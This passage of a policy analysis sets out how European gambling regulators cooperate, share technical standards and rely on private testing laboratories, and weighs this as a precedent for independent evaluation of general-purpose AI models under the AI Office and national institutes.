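In November 2025 Britain joined Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain in working together against unlicensed gambling. The arrangement was signed on 12 November, according to IMGL Magazine (2026), and the regulators published a joint statement on 25 November. According to the Gambling Commission's *Regulators call for stronger measures against illegal online gambling* (2025), they promised to share information on illegal operators, press online platforms to block those operators' advertising, and exchange methods of investigating and punishing them.

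The regulators are not known to have published any joint results. *Global approaches to tackling illegal gambling*, by IAGR, the international association of gambling regulators, reports that the Gambling Commission counted 208,088 enforcement actions of its own in the year to September 2025, most often requests to search engines to make illegal sites harder to find. That figure predates the arrangement, so it can't show whether the arrangement works.

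Membership of these groups changes with the subject. In June 2026 regulators from Switzerland and eight EU states warned prediction markets, which take bets on events such as elections, to follow local law during the football World Cup. Britain's regulator did not sign the warning, according to Focus Gaming News' *European gambling regulators issue joint warning over prediction market risks*.

In these arrangements, the Gambling Commission can offer other regulators something in return, because it can act against sites they report. AISI can't offer the AI Office anything similar.

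### European standards for gambling

Gambling regulators can use common European technical standards even though they have no common EU gambling law. In 2021 CEN published EN 17531 at the European Commission's request, describing how online operators can report data to the authorities that supervise them. If several regulators used it, an operator could build one reporting system instead of many. But the standard is voluntary, and each regulator decides what data to require.

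In 2025, national standards bodies approved another standard, on "markers of harm", the changes in a customer's behaviour that may show a gambling problem. A trade association of online operators had proposed it. The Commission had not requested the standard, so BSI could vote on the same terms as its German counterpart, but no EU law gives it a presumption of conformity.

### Laboratories that several regulators trust

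Much of the practical expertise is in private laboratories such as BMM Testlabs, eCOGRA and Gaming Laboratories International. A regulator may approve laboratories by name, as the Gambling Commission does, or accept those with a particular accreditation. A laboratory in London or Las Vegas can test games for several EU states without a treaty because each regulator decides for itself which laboratories to accept.

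If a company wants to offer a new slot game in Britain and Malta, the laboratory examines the game's code, checks that its random numbers are unpredictable and calculates the share of stakes it pays back. For example, a game that pays 20 times the stake on 4% of spins and twice the stake on 8% returns 96% of stakes in the long run (20 × 4% + 2 × 8%). The laboratory can confirm this from the game's mathematics, then simulate millions of spins to check that the software behaves as designed. It does most of this work once and reports the results against each country's requirements.

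Gambling regulation is the nearest existing precedent for a private AI evaluator. An organisation such as Apollo Research or METR could test a general-purpose model once and write separate reports for the AI Office and the British and American institutes. Each authority would decide for itself whether to trust the evaluator, as gambling regulators do. Article 39 would still require an agreement with the EU for high-risk systems that need a notified body.

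The comparison with AI is limited because AI models are harder to test than slot games. A laboratory can calculate a slot game's odds, but nobody can calculate from a model's code how often it will help an attacker. A laboratory can also identify the exact version of a game it approved and test it again when the code changes, which is harder with AI models because developers change them often.

Gambling laboratories can also insist on seeing a game's code because an operator can't legally offer games it hasn't submitted for testing. But the developer of a general-purpose AI model can limit what an evaluator sees, or choose a different evaluator, unless the AI Office steps in.

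In both gambling and AI, the company being tested usually pays for the testing. Gambling regulators can limit this conflict of interest by withdrawing a laboratory's approval, which would lose it far more than one client. The AI Office could do something similar if it published a list of evaluators it trusted. It would need enough evaluators on the list to be able to remove one, and even the gambling market is becoming more concentrated, with BMM combining with eCOGRA (Evans, 2026, *BMM founder moves to executive chair after 20 years as chief executive*).
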